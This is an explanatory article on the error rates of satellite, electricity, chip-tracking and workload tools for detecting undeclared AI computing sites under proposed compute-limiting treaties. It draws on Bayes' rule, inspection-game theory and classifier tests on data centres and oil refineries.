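# How reliable are automated tools for finding undeclared AI computing sites under a treaty?

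## What the tools look for and how their errors are counted

Several research groups have drafted international agreements that would cap the computing power anyone may use to develop artificial intelligence (AI), or would require its owners to register it. Under any of these drafts, inspectors can enforce the rules only on computers they know about, so someone has to find the rest. Much of that search would be done by software that sorts satellite images, picks out odd patterns in electricity or customs data, or infers from a chip's behaviour what kind of job it is running. The software produces flags, which are notices that a site, a shipment or a computing job may break the rules. A flag is only a lead, because the software can flag a hospital by mistake. It can also miss a hidden computing hall.

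No treaty limiting computing power is in force, so claims about how well such a limit could be policed concern a hypothetical regime. The diplomacy under way in early December 2026 had more modest aims. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the two countries agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". In November, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said he expected it to produce an exchange of good practice in testing advanced models before release and a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Neither concerns how much computing power a country may run. After presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen later that month, Bessent also spoke of an understanding that humans must stay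 involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contains this understanding, and quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation". The two presidents expected to meet again in Miami in December. The United Nations had planned an informal General Assembly session on AI for 15 December, ahead of a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in May 2027, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*

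### What would count as a violation

Computing power appeals to treaty drafters because they can measure it. The fullest draft treaty appears in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. Its drafters would rather limit what AI systems can do, but nobody can confidently predict a system's abilities before training, the long computation that sets a model's internal parameters. They therefore limit the size of that computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval and monitoring above 10^22. The ban would cover systems of a size that companies have already built, since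 the draft puts DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Computing power is also easier to control because frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and a handful of firms control the steps of making them. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways a party could break an agreement like this. It could run an undeclared site, meaning a facility holding AI chips that it has not reported as the agreement requires, or it could run a forbidden job at a known site. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, makes the same distinction in terms of what inspectors must check. They must confirm that the owners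 of known data centres have accounted for all the work their chips do, and that no actor has a hidden data centre or a large, scattered collection of chips that could work as one.

The drafts differ widely on how small an undeclared site can be. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip; 10,000 H100s draw roughly 10 megawatts. Scher and colleagues allow no more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities, about $500,000 worth of chips at 2025 prices. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals and found that only four set numbers. Two of those, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues and by Anthony Aguirre, start licensing at 10^17 and 10^18 operations per second, or about 100 and 1,000 H100-equivalents. A building with 50 H100s would be an undeclared site under Scher and colleagues' draft but would fall below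 the licensing thresholds in the other two.

Some agreements might contain no cap. An article in War on the Rocks, a US defence-policy publication, describes a hypothetical agreement in which the United States and China promise only to declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them. Development would continue, and both sides would get warning. The violation would be the failure to declare, so a declared run could be allowed while a physically identical undeclared run broke the rule.

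### The tools

Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include satellite surveillance. Satellite images can reveal a data centre by its cooling equipment. A hall with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which in the United States are common only on much bigger buildings. Infrared images also show waste heat, though Wasil and colleagues point out that an owner can mask it by building underground or pumping the heat into a large body of water. Treaties use the term "national technical means" for a state's own satellites and other remote sensors, which it can use without asking the country it is observing.

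Electricity data come from a utility's records or, if those are unavailable, from espionage. Software searches the data for a load that is high and steady around the clock, unlike that of most commercial buildings, which rises and falls with the working day.

Customs and chip records track the hardware instead of the building. A surge of chip imports far beyond what a region's declared facilities need would be a warning sign, as would a chip that is not at its registered location. Some designs would let chips prove their rough location by how fast they respond to servers around the world. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect tracking chips to be more reliable than searching for secret data centres, partly because the supply chain is narrow and partly because many small sites may soon be able to train a model together.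 The records are currently missing many chips. Epoch AI, a research institute, could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the company that owns them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the rest, which would still leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for.

Chip telemetry is data measured on or beside a chip, such as its activity logs, power draw and traffic with other chips. A workload classifier is software that uses these measurements to infer what kind of job the chip is doing. It works only on chips that inspectors already know about and have fitted with the right equipment, so it is best suited to catching forbidden work at declared sites. Scher and Thiergart judge that it is likely difficult to tell jobs apart by power draw alone when a well-resourced state is trying to disguise them. Baker and colleagues say that engineers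 have not yet built or stress-tested many of these devices.

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellite search is reliable for sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents and up, if nobody is hiding anything. They note that this figure rests on one open analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. It is 625 times the draft treaty's limit of 16, and a site well below the satellite range could still do serious damage to the agreement. At the H100's rated speed of about 10^15 operations per second, a thousand chips would reach the banned 10^24 operations in about twelve days, or perhaps a month at the efficiency of a real training run. That site would draw around one megawatt. Sixteen chips would need two years even at full speed, which is why the draft sets its limit there.

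### Three questions behind one flag

A flag on a building can mean that the building is a data centre, that it holds AI chips, or that its existence or use breaks the agreement. Evidence for one of these claims can be very weak evidence for the next.

Even the basic claim that a building is a data centre can be wrong, because other buildings share the features the tools look for. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents is usually cooled by a row of air-cooled chillers, which hospitals, hotels and supermarkets also have. A site with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units. In electricity data, refrigerated buildings, telephone exchanges and factories that run continuously all show the flat load that the software searches for.

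Outside observers mostly cannot tell whether a real data centre holds AI chips. Cryptocurrency mines are hard to tell apart from AI sites because they are also buildings full of computers, with a steady power draw and a great deal of waste heat, but their machines are typically built for mining and are no use for training AI. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, some as large as 500 megawatts. Even inspectors inside a building could disagree about whether its chips count as AI chips. Scher and colleagues admit that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips, so they resort to counting total capacity.

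Whether a data centre full of AI chips breaks the treaty depends on facts that images don't show: whether the owner filed a declaration, whether the host state has signed, how many chips are inside, and whether the treaty's authority granted an exemption. Scher and colleagues would let that authority exempt work on self-driving vehicles, medical technology and safety testing, in some cases above the general ban's threshold. The article in War on the Rocks adds that one cluster of chips may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. An image classifier can therefore correctly identify a data centre and still lead to a false accusation. Similarly, a workload classifier may correctly infer that some chips are training a model when the run is too small to need permission or already has it. Inspectors will often have to visit the site to settle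 the question, under whatever inspection rights the treaty gives them.

When a published test scores a tool against a list of known data centres, it measures the tool's error rate for finding data centres, which should not be quoted as an error rate for finding violations.

Koopmanschap and Barten recommend satellite search as a first filter, with corroboration from other measures. Corroboration is most useful when it comes from a source whose errors have different causes. For example, a cryptocurrency mine would look like an AI computing site in both thermal images and electricity data. Import records could distinguish the two because they list the kind of chip.

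### Counting the errors

Suppose software examines 1,000 data centres, of which 20 are undeclared AI sites and the other 980 break no rule. The software scores each one from 0 to 100 for how much it resembles an undeclared AI site. Its operators choose an alarm threshold, the score at which it raises a flag. The example is invented, but 1,000 is a realistic total. Koopmanschap and Barten use a 2023 estimate, which is probably too low, of between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide.

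| Alarm threshold | Undeclared sites flagged | Undeclared sites missed | Innocent sites flagged | Innocent sites not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 19 | 1 | 196 | 784 |
| Middle | 16 | 4 | 49 | 931 |
| High | 10 | 10 | 5 | 975 |
| Never raises a flag | 0 | 20 | 0 | 980 |

An innocent site that a tool flags is a false positive, and an undeclared site that it doesn't flag is a false negative, or miss. The four rates below are calculated for the middle threshold.

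- The detection rate is the share of real violations that the tool flags: 16 of 20, or 80%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of innocent cases that it flags: 49 of 980, or 5%.
- Precision is the share of flags that are correct: 16 of 65, or about 25%.
- The base rate is the share of all examined cases that are real violations, before any flag: 20 of 1,000, or 2%.

People often confuse the false-positive rate, which is the share of innocent sites that get flagged, with the share of flags that are wrong. In this example the false-positive rate is 5%, yet three in four flags are wrong, rather than one in twenty, because innocent sites far outnumber guilty ones. The rarer violations are, the larger the share of wrong flags. Precision also depends on what a flag is taken to claim. All 65 flags point at genuine data centres, so if the claim is only "this is a data centre", their precision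 is 100%.

Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. When the operators move from the middle setting to the low one, they catch three more undeclared sites but make 147 more false accusations. When they move from the middle setting to the high one, they make 44 fewer false accusations but miss six more undeclared sites. Better software can reduce both kinds of error at once.

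The software also cannot determine where the threshold belongs, since that depends on how harmful a miss is compared with a false accusation. Arms control negotiators faced a similar problem in early 1963, when seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. The article in War on the Rocks treats both numbers as political judgements about how much doubt each government would accept. The two governments left this and several other disagreements unresolved, and the treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests.

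A single accuracy figure, the share of all cases that a tool classifies correctly, hides this choice. The middle setting finds 16 of the 20 violators and classifies about 947 of 1,000 sites correctly, or 94.7%. A tool that never raises a flag finds no violators but is right about 980 sites, or 98%, because almost every site is innocent. The high setting is the most accurate of the three, at 98.5%, but misses half of the undeclared sites. When violations are rare, a tool can have high accuracy while missing many or all of them, so a claim that a tool is "98% accurate" means little without its detection rate and false-positive rate.

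With enough access, inspectors in the field could follow up a tool's flags and work out its precision, which is the share of flags that were correct. But they could not count the sites it missed, because a site that no tool flags and nobody reports looks the same as an innocent one. To estimate a detection rate, researchers need a set of sites whose true status they already know.

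## What calculation shows about rare violations and false alarms

Even if someone has measured a tool's detection rate and false-positive rate exactly, the precision of its flags still depends on the base rate. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, combines the three numbers:

precision = (base rate × detection rate) ÷ [(base rate × detection rate) + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate]

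The numerator is the share of all buildings that are violations and that the tool flags. The denominator adds the share that are innocent but flagged, which gives the total share of buildings that the tool flags.

Governments have sometimes rated verification by the detection rate alone. In 1979 the US defense secretary, Harold Brown, described a scale on which the intelligence agencies had "high confidence" in any method with a 90% to 100% chance of detecting a violation. In *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, a game-theoretic study of arms control, O'Neill (1991) objects that a government could score perfectly on this scale by declaring a violation every time, however weak the evidence.

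### A million buildings and five hidden sites

In an invented example, a country has 1,000,000 buildings, five of which are undeclared sites. A tool finds 90% of undeclared sites and wrongly flags 1% of other buildings. On average, it flags 4.5 of the five sites and about 10,000 other buildings, so roughly one flag in 2,200 is correct, a precision of 0.045%.

The operators can remove most false flags by adding tools of the same quality and keeping only the buildings that every tool flags. How well this works depends on whether the tools make mistakes independently.

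| Tools that must agree | Undeclared sites flagged | Innocent buildings flagged | Precision | Overall detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 4.5 | 10,000 | 0.045% | 90% |
| Two, independent errors | 4.05 | 100 | 3.9% | 81% |
| Three, independent errors | 3.6 | 1 | 78% | 73% |
| Two, where the second repeats half of the first tool's false flags | 4.05 | 5,000 | 0.08% | 81% |

Before any flag, the odds that a given building is an undeclared site are about 1 to 200,000. A flag multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the detection rate divided by the false-positive rate, or 90 here. Two independent flags multiply the odds by 8,100, and three multiply them by 729,000, raising them to about 3.6 to 1. O'Neill treats the likelihood ratio as the strength of the evidence and separates it from what the observer believed beforehand, so two analysts with different starting beliefs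 can reason correctly from the same evidence and still disagree.

Prior information can help inspectors more than an extra sensor. If an informant has narrowed the search to ten buildings, one of which is certainly the hidden site, a single flag from the same tool is correct 91% of the time. Without such a tip, the tool alone would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 222,000 for half of its flags to be correct.

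Requiring agreement also makes the search miss more real sites, because every tool must flag a site before it counts. With three tools, the search misses 27% of undeclared sites instead of 10%. If the operators instead investigated any building flagged by at least one of the three tools, they would find 99.9% of undeclared sites but also have nearly 30,000 false flags. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that combining independent methods will raise the chance of detection. This is true if a flag from any one method is enough to start an inquiry, but requiring all the methods to agree lowers the chance.

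### Why two cooling sensors are not two witnesses

In the last row of the table, the second tool, tested alone, still finds 90% of undeclared sites and flags only 1% of all innocent buildings, or about 10,000. But the first tool has already flagged half of those 10,000. The benefit of combining the tools depends on how often the second one flags an innocent building that the first has flagged. That rate is 50% here, rather than the 1% it would be if the tools' errors were independent, so the second flag multiplies the odds that a building is an undeclared site by only 1.8 instead of 90.

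Real sensors can easily share errors in this way. Satellite photographs and thermal images both pick up a data centre's cooling equipment. Aerial photographs can show the same roof in much finer detail and from an angle, but as Koopmanschap and Barten point out, they still show only the outside of the building. A hospital with a large row of chillers could set off false alarms from all three, because each method involves inferring "a lot of AI chips" from "a lot of cooling". That inference can be wrong even when the photographs are sharp and the temperatures are correct.

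Koopmanschap and Barten cite US building statistics that give an idea of how many buildings are open to this mistake. In these statistics, 3% of commercial buildings have central chillers of the kind that would cool about 1,000 H100-equivalents, and 43% have packaged air-conditioning units like those on a site with 100. A tool that flagged every building with the right cooling equipment would flag 30,000 buildings per million in the first case and 430,000 in the second. A second cooling sensor would mostly flag the same buildings.

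Electricity records and evidence of cooling are also partly dependent, since a refrigerated warehouse has both heavy cooling equipment and a flat electrical load. Chip import records are better to combine with either source.

A shared cause can also make two tools miss the same site. If a state pumps its waste heat into a lake, it may hide the site from every sensor that looks for hot air or rooftop chillers. Two tools that each miss 10% of sites would both miss only 1% if their errors were independent, but they could both miss nearly 10% if they depend on the same visible cooling. Designers can check for shared false flags by running both tools on the same innocent buildings and counting how many both flag, which can't be worked out from separately published error rates.

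### How many innocent data centres there are

Published estimates of the number of data centres give the example some scale, though they differ in what they count. Pilz and Heim (2023) estimated in *Compute at Scale* that the world had about 140 data centres above 100 megawatts, by adding up what the big technology companies reported and checking the result against the industry's electricity use. They estimated that about 400 were between 10 and 100 megawatts, and that 10,000 to 30,000 were above 0.1 megawatts, which is about the power that 100 H100s need. Their ranges are only 70% confidence intervals, and they expected to have missed many small company-owned sites and many sites in China.

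These figures are now mostly out of date. Synergy Research Group, a market-analysis firm, counts the large data centres run by the biggest cloud and internet companies, known as hyperscale sites. *Hyperscale Data Center Count Hits 1,136* (2025) gives its total for the end of 2024, and *Hyperscale Operators to Account for 67% of all Data Center Capacity* gives 1,360 a year later, an increase of a fifth. These sites hold only 48% of the world's data-centre capacity. *Synergy Reports that U.S. Data Center Capacity Will Continue to Balloon* (2026) lists almost 1,500 further large data centres in the pipeline in July 2026, from all kinds of operators. Synergy counts sites by operator, not by power draw, so its totals don't extend Pilz and Heim's series.

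Searching only data centres would raise the base rate, but it would probably raise the tool's false-positive rate too. If the tool from the example kept its 1% false-positive rate and five undeclared sites were hidden among 1,000 large data centres, it would raise about ten false flags, and 31% of all its flags would be correct. Among 30,000 data centres of all sizes, it would raise about 300 false flags, and 1.5% of all its flags would be correct. The false-positive rate would probably be higher than 1% because most of a million buildings are houses and shops that no sensible tool would flag, while a pool of data centres contains only hard cases. A tool that has learned to recognise data centres would flag nearly all of them.

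The lists are more useful for clearing flags. Inspectors can match each flag against the declared sites and close many cases without a visit. But an undeclared site may well be missing from every list, and it need not resemble the listed sites. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) covers 403 American sites with a median floor area of about 20,400 square metres and a median consumption of 209 gigawatt-hours a year, or an average draw of about 24 megawatts. A hall with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs less than half that power and about a tenth of the floor space.

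A search for smaller sites may have to cover more than a million buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten note that 100 kilowatts, enough for 100 H100s, is an ordinary load for a mid-size commercial electricity customer, and that there are millions of such customers.

The number of undeclared sites is much harder to estimate than the number of innocent ones, but chip records give a rough upper limit. About a million AI chips may remain unaccounted for after further tracing, enough for at most 100 undeclared sites of 10,000 chips each. Even if all 100 were among the example's million buildings, a single tool's precision would be below 1%.

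Uncertainty about the number of undeclared sites matters more when three tools must agree before a site is flagged. The share of these joint flags that are correct is zero if there are no undeclared sites, 42% if there is one, 78% if there are five, and 97% if there are 50. An inspector who doesn't know how many sites exist can't quote any of these figures as the precision of the search.

### When cheating pays

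The calculations so far have treated the number of undeclared sites as fixed. In practice, a state decides whether to build one based partly on how likely it is to get caught. Game theorists study this choice with inspection games, in which an inspector and a party that may cheat each choose the best response to the other. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned early studies of such games in the 1960s. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) treats the problem as an extension of a statistical test, which can go wrong by raising a false alarm or by missing a violation.

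A simple version needs four quantities. Let d be the detection rate, f the false-alarm rate, P the penalty for a party that the inspector finds guilty and g the gain from cheating. A party that cheats gains g and expects to lose dP. A party that complies gains nothing and still expects to lose fP, because the inspector sometimes punishes the innocent. Complying is the better choice when

(d − f)P > g

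False alarms weaken deterrence because they lower the reward for behaving well. In this formula, an extra percentage point of false alarms weakens deterrence as much as an extra percentage point of misses. In the earlier example of 1,000 data centres, the low alarm threshold has a detection rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 20%, while the middle threshold has rates of 80% and 5%. The detection rate minus the false-positive rate (d − f) is 0.75 in both cases, so the penalty must be at least a third larger than the gain to deter the owner of a single data centre. The high threshold is the most accurate of the three, but its d − f is only about 0.5, so the penalty must be at least about twice the gain.

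Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, gives a more general condition. If L is the cost of a false alarm to an innocent party, and a cheater who gets caught loses P and also forfeits its gain, the party complies when

dP − fL > (1 − d)g

The simpler formula is the special case in which a false alarm does as much harm as a correct finding of guilt and the cheater keeps its gain even when caught. The second assumption is plausible for AI, since a trained model is a file that its owner can copy and hide. The first overstates the harm of a false alarm if it leads only to an unwelcome visit. If a false alarm does only a tenth as much harm as the penalty, the low threshold deters better than the middle one, because the extra false alarms do little harm.

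Avenhaus also finds that steady compliance cannot last if false alarms are possible and harm the inspector too. Once the inspector is sure that the other side is complying, every alarm must be false, so it does better by not checking. The other side can then cheat safely. In equilibrium, the inspector sometimes checks and the other side sometimes cheats. The odds of cheating equal the false-alarm rate divided by the detection rate, multiplied by the ratio of the inspector's loss from a false alarm to its gain from catching a violation instead of missing it. If that loss and gain are equal, a tool with 80% detection and 5% false alarms leaves the odds of cheating at 1 to 16. Doubling the false-alarm rate makes them 1 to 8.

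As a result, when costs are equal, half of all flags are correct however good the tool is, because there is less cheating when the tool is better. Bayes' rule gives the odds that a flag is correct by multiplying the odds of cheating by the tool's likelihood ratio. In this game, the odds of cheating are proportional to the inverse of that ratio, so the ratio cancels.

O'Neill gives a numerical example in which a better test's flags are right less often. His original test flags 30% of violations and 20% of innocent cases, and the improved one flags 76% and 10%. The improved test lowers the probability of cheating from 53% to 12%, but a "guilty" result is right only 50% of the time, down from 63%. The inspecting government is still better off, since there is less cheating and an "innocent" result is much more trustworthy. O'Neill chose these numbers to prove that the effect can occur, so they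 don't indicate how large it would be under an AI treaty. The example does show that low precision in the field can be a sign of successful deterrence.

Avenhaus proposes that the inspector commit to always checking and credibly announce its false-alarm rate in advance. Its best choice is then the lowest rate at which the other side still doesn't benefit from cheating, which makes compliance stable. Any lower rate would require a stricter standard of evidence, which would let too many violations through. For a treaty on computing power, this supports writing the alarm threshold and a fixed schedule of checks into the text, so that neither changes with how much the inspectors trust the other side.

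### Unknown rates and uncertain penalties

All these results assume that both sides know d and f, but nobody can know them very precisely for rare events. In the example, one tool needs a false-positive rate of 1 in 222,000 for half its flags to be right. To show with 95% confidence that a tool's rate is below that, researchers would have to run it on about 670,000 innocent buildings without a false flag.

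A detection rate measured on sites that nobody tried to hide is also likely to overstate how often a tool would find sites that a state is trying to hide. Avenhaus gives the example of ticket inspections on Munich's public transport. The model predicted that the inspectors would break even, but in 1997 the city treasurer complained that they brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus suggests this was partly because habitual fare dodgers recognised the inspectors before they could check anyone. Koopmanschap and Barten similarly say that even sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out if a state is actively concealing them.

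The formula also needs the false-alarm rate for a whole state, because a treaty would penalise states, and each state has many buildings. Suppose all million buildings in the example belong to one state, and the treaty penalises it if three independent tools all flag any one of them. The tools produce one false joint flag on average, so an innocent state has about a 63% chance of being punished. A state with five undeclared sites is almost certain to be punished, so d − f is only 0.37 and the penalty must be 2.7 times the gain to deter cheating. If a flag from one tool were enough, innocent and guilty states would both almost certainly be punished, and no penalty would be large enough to deter cheating.

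Inspection visits could solve most of this problem. If inspectors check each flagged building and clear the innocent ones before anyone imposes a penalty, f falls close to zero while the chance of catching at least one of the five sites stays above 99%. This would take about five visits with three tools, but 10,000 with one. The software's false-positive rate then mainly determines the inspectors' workload, and how well the treaty deters violations depends on the error rates of the whole procedure.

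The penalty, like the rates, can vary, because other governments have to agree to impose it. They may refuse if earlier accusations turned out to be wrong or if the accused can plausibly blame a faulty sensor. A potential cheater will therefore discount P by the chance that nothing happens. Even a perfect tool (d = 1 and f = 0) will not stop a government that expects to gain more from cheating than it could lose, because the condition is still P > g.

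Finally, detection has to come in time. *Timely inspection and deterrence* adds a critical time to the inspection game, the longest delay after which detection still serves the agreement's purpose. A thousand H100s could finish a banned training run in perhaps a month. If the purpose is to stop such a run, a tool that finds 90% of undeclared sites within a year may find very few of them soon enough, and d should include only the sites found in time.

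## Tests of image classifiers on sites whose identity is known

Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate of what satellite search can find relies on a single open test of an image classifier for data centres, which the researcher Joshua Clymer published in 2025.

Clymer's classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in his sample but missed the only four below that size, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. A note in the data describes the smallest as a small university cluster.

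Koopmanschap and Barten don't say how many data centres were above 10 megawatts, what sort of images Clymer used, or how often the classifier flagged a building that wasn't a data centre. The last omission matters most, because without a false-positive rate nobody can tell whether inspectors could use the classifier. It can't have flagged everything, since it missed four real data centres. But it might have flagged one ordinary building in ten, which would mean 100,000 false flags in a search of a million buildings, or one in ten thousand, which would mean 100.

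### What four misses can establish

Four sites is a very small sample. A classifier that detects a fraction p of small data centres has a (1 − p)^4 chance of missing four in a row, which drops below 5% only when p is above about 53%. At 95% confidence, the four misses are therefore compatible with any detection rate from zero to about half.

The same arithmetic limits what a perfect score can prove, with misses and detections swapped.

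| Sites tested, with no misses | Highest miss rate still compatible, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 9 | 28% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

If Clymer's sample had 20 data centres above 10 megawatts, for example, his classifier could still miss one in seven data centres of that size. Researchers could use a much larger sample without new technology, since the world has hundreds of data centres above 10 megawatts and thousands of smaller ones. They would have to collect the images and check the labels.

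Testing more sites would also help to establish how large a data centre must be for the classifier to find it. The largest data centre it missed drew 3.2 megawatts, and the smallest it found drew more than 10. The sample included none between those sizes, so the threshold could lie anywhere in that gap, which is roughly 3,200 to 10,000 H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that the test shows detection is possible at 10 megawatts but does not rule it out below that, and that more effort might reveal smaller sites.

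The tested sites are almost certainly not a random sample of the sites that inspectors will be looking for, although the figures in the table are calculated as if they were. A data centre gets into a test set because someone could already identify it, for example from a company announcement or a building permit. A larger sample of the same kind would narrow the margin of error but would not remove this bias.

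### Why cooling equipment sets the limit

The cooling equipment that identifies a data centre in a photograph varies with the size of the site. This is a physical reason to expect a change somewhere near 10 megawatts, and it makes the result more believable than four misses alone would.

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents has cooling towers and large water-cooled chillers, which are economical only above 5 to 10 megawatts. The towers stand in tall rows on the ground beside a hall of only about 2,000 square metres. In a US government survey, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres had a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones.

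Sites of 1,000 H100-equivalents have air-cooled chillers instead of cooling towers. These chillers are long horizontal boxes on a roof or concrete pad, and hospitals and hotels have them too. Central chillers are found in 3% of US commercial buildings, which hold 19% of commercial floor space. Sites of 100 H100-equivalents have only ordinary air-conditioning units, which are found in 43% of commercial buildings, with 58% of the floor space. Sharper images won't help much at this size, because there is nothing distinctive to see.

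Koopmanschap and Barten call a cooling tower on a small building anomalous and a chiller on a small building unremarkable. But the survey figure is 3% in both cases, so a classifier that looked only for the presence of a tower would overwhelm inspectors with false flags even at 10 megawatts. The large site must stand out because its array is large relative to the building, since the towers on smaller commercial buildings are mostly modest rooftop units. The survey doesn't count how many small buildings have a full-sized array, which would give a rough idea of the false-positive rate that Clymer's test does not establish.

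Thermal images might supply a different clue. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a working data centre may stay within a narrow range of temperatures all day, because its chips and cooling never stop. They rate it as highly feasible for a government to deploy thermal and visual satellite searches within a year, but the rating doesn't include error rates. A cold store would presumably have a steady temperature too.

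### Treaty limits compared with detection limits

The proposed agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include two kinds of limit on a site's computing speed. Owners need a licence or must accept monitoring above the lower limit, and the site is illegal above the higher one. In H100-equivalents, some of these limits are below the range that Clymer tested and others are above it.

| Proposal and rule | H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Clymer's result near this size |
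|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, monitoring | 16 | 16 kilowatts | No sites this small |
| Miotti and colleagues, licence | 100 | 100 kilowatts | No sites this small |
| Aguirre, licence | 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Missed all |
| Miotti and colleagues, ban | 10,000 | 10 megawatts | At the boundary |
| Aguirre, ban | 100,000 | 100 megawatts | Found all above 10 megawatts |

Satellite search could therefore help enforce the two outright bans, at least against owners who aren't hiding anything. It would be almost no help in enforcing the licensing and monitoring rules. The smallest site in Clymer's sample was about 30 times the size of the smallest that Scher and colleagues want to monitor.

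The proposals also limit the total computation in a training run, and the danger from small sites depends on where that limit is set. Suppose an undeclared hall just below 10 megawatts runs 10,000 H100s at 40% of their rated speed. It would take about three days to reach 10^24 operations, the level at which Scher and colleagues set their ban. It would take about a month to reach the 10^25 limit proposed by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, and about eight years to reach the 10^27 limit used by both Miotti and colleagues and Aguirre. With a limit of 10^27, a search that finds only large sites might be good enough, as long as the violator can't link many small sites into one training run.

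Such a high limit may not stay adequate. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given level of ability, so an agreement that aims to prevent dangerous abilities would have to lower its limits over time. They split enforcement into three tasks: controlling the chips at known sites, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the limits fall.

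They also describe a way to rely less on that search. If inspectors could follow every new chip from the factory to a monitored site, no new chips would reach hidden sites, and the search would matter only for chips that already existed when the agreement began. Baker and colleagues similarly argue that whistleblower programmes and records of who has held each chip, which don't depend on what a building looks like from above, could still work if a developer split its computing among fairly small sites.

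### A refinery classifier in the laboratory and in the field

Clymer's test leaves out false positives, and the best available evidence on them comes from a study of oil refineries. *OGNet* (Sheng, Irvin and colleagues, 2020) trained a classifier to find refineries in aerial photographs and then ran it across the continental United States. The study is six years old, and a newer image model would probably make fewer mistakes, but it reports results from both a test on known sites and the nationwide search.

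The researchers started with 149 known refineries and about 6,900 images of other places. Some of those images showed random landscapes, and others showed things that resemble refineries, which the researchers picked with a visual search tool so that the classifier would have to learn the difference. They trained the classifier on most of the images. They then set the alarm threshold on a second batch with 13 refineries, choosing the most precise setting that missed none of those refineries. They kept back 9 refineries and 697 other images for the final test.

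The classifier found all nine refineries and wrongly flagged three other images, one of them a wastewater treatment plant. That gives a detection rate of 100%, precision of 75% and accuracy of 99.6%.

Sheng and colleagues then divided the country into 5,082,722 squares, each 1.25 kilometres across. The classifier flagged 1,902 places, not counting two regions that the researchers excluded because they had so many false flags. Human reviewers confirmed 114 of the places as refineries and 336 as petroleum terminals, where companies store and transfer fuel. So 24% of the flags were correct if both kinds count, and 6% if only refineries count. Grain elevators, water treatment plants and chemical plants were typical false flags.

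Precision fell sharply in the national search because refineries made up about 1 in 80 of the test images but only about 1 in 35,000 of the squares. The classifier was no worse at rejecting places without refineries. It wrongly flagged about 1 in 230 such images in the test and produced about one false flag per 3,500 squares across the country. The national figure somewhat understates the true rate because the researchers merged neighbouring flagged squares and left out the two bad regions. The national rate was lower partly because the test contained so many deliberate look-alikes. Inspectors can learn almost nothing from precision on a test set about the precision they will get in a search.

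The detection rate also fell. The classifier found 108 of the 147 refineries listed across four public databases, or 73.5%. In close to half of the 39 apparent misses, the listed location was more than 5 kilometres from the real refinery. That leaves roughly 20 real misses, or about one refinery in seven, which is well below the 28% miss rate that is still consistent with a perfect score on nine sites. Even this result probably overstates how well the classifier would do on unfamiliar sites, because it had trained on 127 American refineries, and most of the 147 must have been among them.

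Wrong locations like these can distort tests of a data-centre classifier, because mistakes in the list of known sites look like mistakes by the classifier. The researchers had to check the photographs to tell the two apart.

The classifier was useful despite its false flags. It reduced five million squares to 1,902 places that people could check by eye. It also found 148 facilities that were in none of the four databases or the training images: 142 terminals and six refineries, one of them abandoned. These were the closest the study came to finding undeclared sites, although nobody was hiding the facilities, which had either dropped out of the records or never been added.

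### Why scores fall in unfamiliar places

An image classifier learns whatever features separate the positive examples from the negative ones in its training images. For refineries, these will include the round storage tanks, but they may also include things unrelated to refining oil, such as soil colour, local roofing materials, the season or the camera. These incidental features change in another country, so the classifier can miss refineries that lack them and flag other sites that have them.

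Sheng and colleagues ran into a mild version of this problem within one country, using one set of aerial photographs, when two regions produced so many false flags that the team filtered them out. A treaty inspectorate could not do the same, because its detection rate would be zero in any region it dropped from the search.

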